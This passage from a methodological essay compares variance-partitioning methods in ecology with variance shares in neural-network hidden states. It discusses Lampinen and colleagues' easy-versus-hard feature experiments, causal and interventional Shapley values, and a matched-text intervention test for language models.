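Lewontin concludes that researchers should stop looking for better ways to estimate useless quantities, which seems too harsh for hidden states. A share from a balanced design describes a fixed network's response to a known set of texts, and anyone can test it on other texts. The objection is much stronger for correlated sources, because their shares are uncertain even for the text used to compute them.

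### Tests against known processes in ecology

Ecologists often use variation partitioning to infer why species live where they do. They conclude that species settle where conditions suit them if the environment explains most of the variation, but suspect dispersal limitation, meaning that species have not been able to spread, if location explains most of it. Ecologists have tested these inferences on communities whose history they controlled.

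Gilbert and Bennett (2010), in *Partitioning variation in ecological communities*, simulated communities, sampled them in several realistic ways, and applied the most common partitioning methods. One compares the differences between sites with the distances between them. The others are regressions that describe location by a cubic polynomial, as in the first analyses of the mite data, or by one of two sets of finer spatial functions.

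No method correctly recovered the environmental and spatial components. The distance-based method underestimated spatial variation, and the regressions underestimated environmental variation. The finer spatial functions often inflated R², apparently because the selection procedure kept functions unrelated to the species. Other selection procedures did not solve this.

These are mostly failures of estimation, which better statistics might reduce. Smith and Lundholm (2010), in *Variation partitioning as a tool to distinguish between niche and neutral processes*, found a deeper problem. They simulated ecological communities shaped by different combinations of environmental control and dispersal limitation, and the two processes interacted. As environmental control grew stronger, the variance explained by the environment often rose and then fell. A stronger cause can therefore explain a smaller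 share of the variance, and the same share can result from either a weak or a strong cause.

Simulations might leave out something that matters in nature, so Fox (2015), in *Variance partitioning methods for inferring the processes driving metacommunity structure*, used living organisms. Fox kept competing single-celled species in small containers and varied how often they moved between containers, container size, the arrangement of environments, and each species' starting location. Fox then applied variation partitioning to the differences between containers.

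The unexplained and shared components were usually the largest, and often exceeded 30% of the variation. The relative sizes of the components did not change systematically with the rate of movement, the size of the containers or the starting conditions. This was close to a best case for the method, because Fox knew the relevant environmental variables and set the rate of movement. However, the report is a conference abstract and gives few numbers.

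The difficulty arises partly because no variable in the regression measures dispersal, so ecologists have to infer it from spatial patterns. The results are therefore most worrying for sources that stand in for something unmeasured, as position in a text can. They apply less to the current word, which the network receives directly.

### Equal importance but unequal variance

Neural networks allow a similar test, because a researcher can decide what a network has to learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

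They then regressed the last layer before the output on each feature separately and scored the regressions on held-out data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed these experiments, puts the easy feature's share of the variance at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%. Each feature determined one of the two outputs, so the features were equally important to what the network did. They were also statistically independent, so correlation between them can't explain the mismatch.

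The order of learning explains some of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance associated with it keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

Another reason is that a network can compute the hard feature in several ways, and each produces intermediate patterns that the final odd-or-even value doesn't capture. The researchers therefore replaced that value with a label for each pattern of the four inputs. With these labels, and with the hard feature trained first, the gap disappeared, so the hard feature's small share partly reflects how they defined the source.

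Features that were present in only 10% of the lists also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because the network learns common features earlier. But some of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 if it is present half the time and 0.09 if it is present 10% of the time. Even if the network's state moved equally far for both, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance, which is the point Lewontin made about populations.

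The researchers found similar patterns in transformers that classified sequences of letters. Near the output, features generally explained more variance if they were simpler or if the transformer had to report them earlier. With English sentences, the identity of a noun explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has more possible values.

Simple features don't always explain more variance than complex ones. In one image experiment, shape explained more variance than colour in a ResNet, a common type of network, although the network learned colour faster. In some small networks, the hard feature also explained slightly more variance at the end of training, depending on the training method. A researcher therefore can't correct the shares by assuming a fixed bias towards simple features.

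To check that the small share still mattered, Lampinen and colleagues changed the states of one trained network directly. For each feature, they took the difference between the predicted states with and without the feature, then added multiples of this difference to the network's states or subtracted them. Moving along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test item and left its answers about the hard feature unchanged. Moving along the hard feature's direction likewise reversed only the answers about the hard feature, except that extremely large changes also affected the easy feature. Smaller changes were enough to reverse the answers about the hard feature.

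A feature's effect on an output depends on how far it moves the state and on how strongly the output responds to that movement. Variance measures only the square of the distance moved. The example below uses invented numbers, with each feature present half the time.

| | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance it moves the state | 8 | 2 |
| Variance it explains | 16 | 1 |
| Response of the output per unit | 1 | 4 |
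| Effect on the output | 8 | 8 |

A small share of variance is therefore poor evidence that a feature is unimportant. Dropping low-variance directions can remove the feature entirely. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

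A large share of variance doesn't prove importance either. Lampinen and colleagues note that a layer feeding only two outputs can influence them through at most two dimensions, so variation in all the others has no effect on the network's answers. Ignoring variance altogether would not help, because this irrelevant variation would then get as much weight as the rest. Variance is still useful in these experiments because it shows how much disturbance a signal can withstand before the answer changes.

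### Causal versions of the Shapley value

Some versions of the Shapley value add causal assumptions to the subset table. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which every cause comes before its effects, the restriction Huettner and Sunder suggested for analysts with causal knowledge. If topic causes word, topic always enters first and gets 0.410, and word gets 0.230. If word causes topic, word gets 0.640 and topic gets nothing.

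The rule needs only an order, but it uses ordinary R² values, so it assumes that an earlier source and a later one are correlated because one causes the other. Suppose instead that genre influences both topic and word, and that topic has no effect on anything. Neither topic nor word comes before the other, so the rule allows both orders and gives topic 0.205 instead of zero.

Interventional Shapley values replace R² itself. For a set of sources S, they use

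v(S) = variance of E[state | do(S = s)].

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Lu and Bourrat explain that do(S = s) means setting the sources S to the values s from outside, which disconnects them from whatever normally determines them. The values s follow the sources' joint distribution in the text. If word causes topic, setting topic changes neither word nor the state, so v(topic) is 0 instead of 0.410.

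The two changes can also be combined. The table gives the shares of topic and word, in that order.

| Rule | Topic causes word | Word causes topic | Genre causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 0.205 and 0.435 | 0.205 and 0.435 | 0.205 and 0.435 |
| Asymmetric | 0.410 and 0.230 | 0 and 0.640 | 0.205 and 0.435 |
| Interventional | 0.205 and 0.435 | 0 and 0.640 | 0 and 0.640 |
| Asymmetric and interventional | 0.410 and 0.230 | 0 and 0.640 | 0 and 0.640 |

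To calculate interventional values from ordinary text, a researcher needs the whole causal diagram and measurements of any common causes, such as genre here. Otherwise, the researcher has to carry out the interventions. Their total may differ from the joint R², because part of that R² may come from an unmeasured cause of both the sources and the state.

Even with the right diagram, an interventional share need not equal the effect of any one change. If topic causes word, topic contributes 0.410 to the variance through word, but its share is half of that because the rule also averages over the order in which word comes first. Shares can also be negative. Suppose topic raises the state by 1 per unit, word lowers it by 0.5 per unit, and genre makes them correlate 0.8. Setting topic alone produces a variance of 1, setting word alone produces 0.25, and setting both produces 0.45. The interventional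 shares are then 0.60 for topic and −0.15 for word, while the ordinary Shapley shares are 0.36 and 0.09.

The name "interventional" can be confusing because some software also uses it for a simpler rule that varies a model's inputs as if they were independent. That rule leaves out any effect of one source on another, so it would give topic zero in every column of the table.

### A test with matched texts

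For a language model, researchers can replace many of these assumptions with experiments. A test of one source could go as follows:

1. Choose two or more values of the source and the range of texts that the claim is about.
2. Write pairs of texts that differ in this source but agree in the others, and measure how far the hidden state moves.
3. Use some of the pairs to find the direction of the change, and swap the state's value along that direction in the remaining pairs.
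4. Compare both effects with the source's variance share.

To test the effect of topic, for example, one could put the word "bank" at the same position in two texts, after a passage about rivers in one and a passage about loans in the other. Changing the topic also changes the earlier words, so each topic needs many different passages. Otherwise the result may be due to a single striking word. The reverse test keeps the passage and replaces "bank" with another word that fits.

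The token's embedding provides a check with a known answer. It depends only on the current word, so it must be identical in both texts. Across ordinary text, topic alone would still explain some of the embedding's variance, but only because topic is correlated with the word.

For the comparison to make sense, the effect and the share need the same units. A suitable measure is half the average squared distance between the two states in a pair, divided by the total variance of the hidden state. The result depends on how the researcher chooses the new value of the source. In the first two-source example, where the sources correlate 0.5, a correct linear regression without missing sources predicts these effects for source 1:

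| Change to source 1 | Expected effect | Matching share |
|---|---|---|
| New value from texts with the same value of source 2 | 0.163 | Last-in share |
| New value from any text, with source 2 fixed | 0.218 | Decorrelated LOCO |
| New value from any text, with source 2 free to respond | 0.360 if source 1 causes source 2, otherwise 0.218 | First-in share, if source 1 causes source 2 |

The Shapley share of 0.262 does not match the result of any of these experiments. Only the last row depends on the causal relation between the sources. Testing it requires changing how the text is produced, for example by asking writers to cover a different topic and letting them choose their own words. Experiments on the network alone can show how it responds to a text, but not why topic and word occur together.

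If the measured effect is much smaller than expected, the source's share probably includes variance caused by something the regression left out. If it is much larger, the response may be nonlinear, or an omitted source may usually offset this one's effect.

The researcher then tests whether the network uses the change. They should estimate the direction from some of the matched pairs, because a regression on topic alone would mix in the effect of the current word. In the remaining pairs, they replace the state's value along this direction with the value from the partner text, leave everything else unchanged, and run the later layers. If replacing the whole passage raises the logit of "loan" by 2 and replacing only the value along this direction raises it by 1.5, the direction reproduces 75% of the effect.

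Making the same swap along random directions shows how much change to expect from any disturbance of that size. Outputs that depend on other sources should stay the same, as in the experiment with the easy and hard features. Swapping natural values is safer than deleting the direction, but self-repair in later layers can still hide part of the effect. Attention can also fetch the original topic from earlier tokens, so the states of those tokens may need to be swapped too.

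If a source has a large share but no effect on the state in matched texts, its share came from correlation. If it changes the state but swapping the direction doesn't change the output, the state carries information that the network doesn't seem to use for that output. A source with a small share but a large effect on the output resembles the hard feature.

These experiments test only the directions that researchers have already found. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the usual methods for finding them favour features with high variance, and that a strong intervention on one feature can mask the contribution of others. Comparing the swap with an exchange of the whole passage partly guards against these problems. If exchanging the passage changes the output by 2 logits and swapping the direction reproduces only 1.5 of them, the other 0.5 must come from elsewhere in the state, from other tokens,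 or from an interaction between them.
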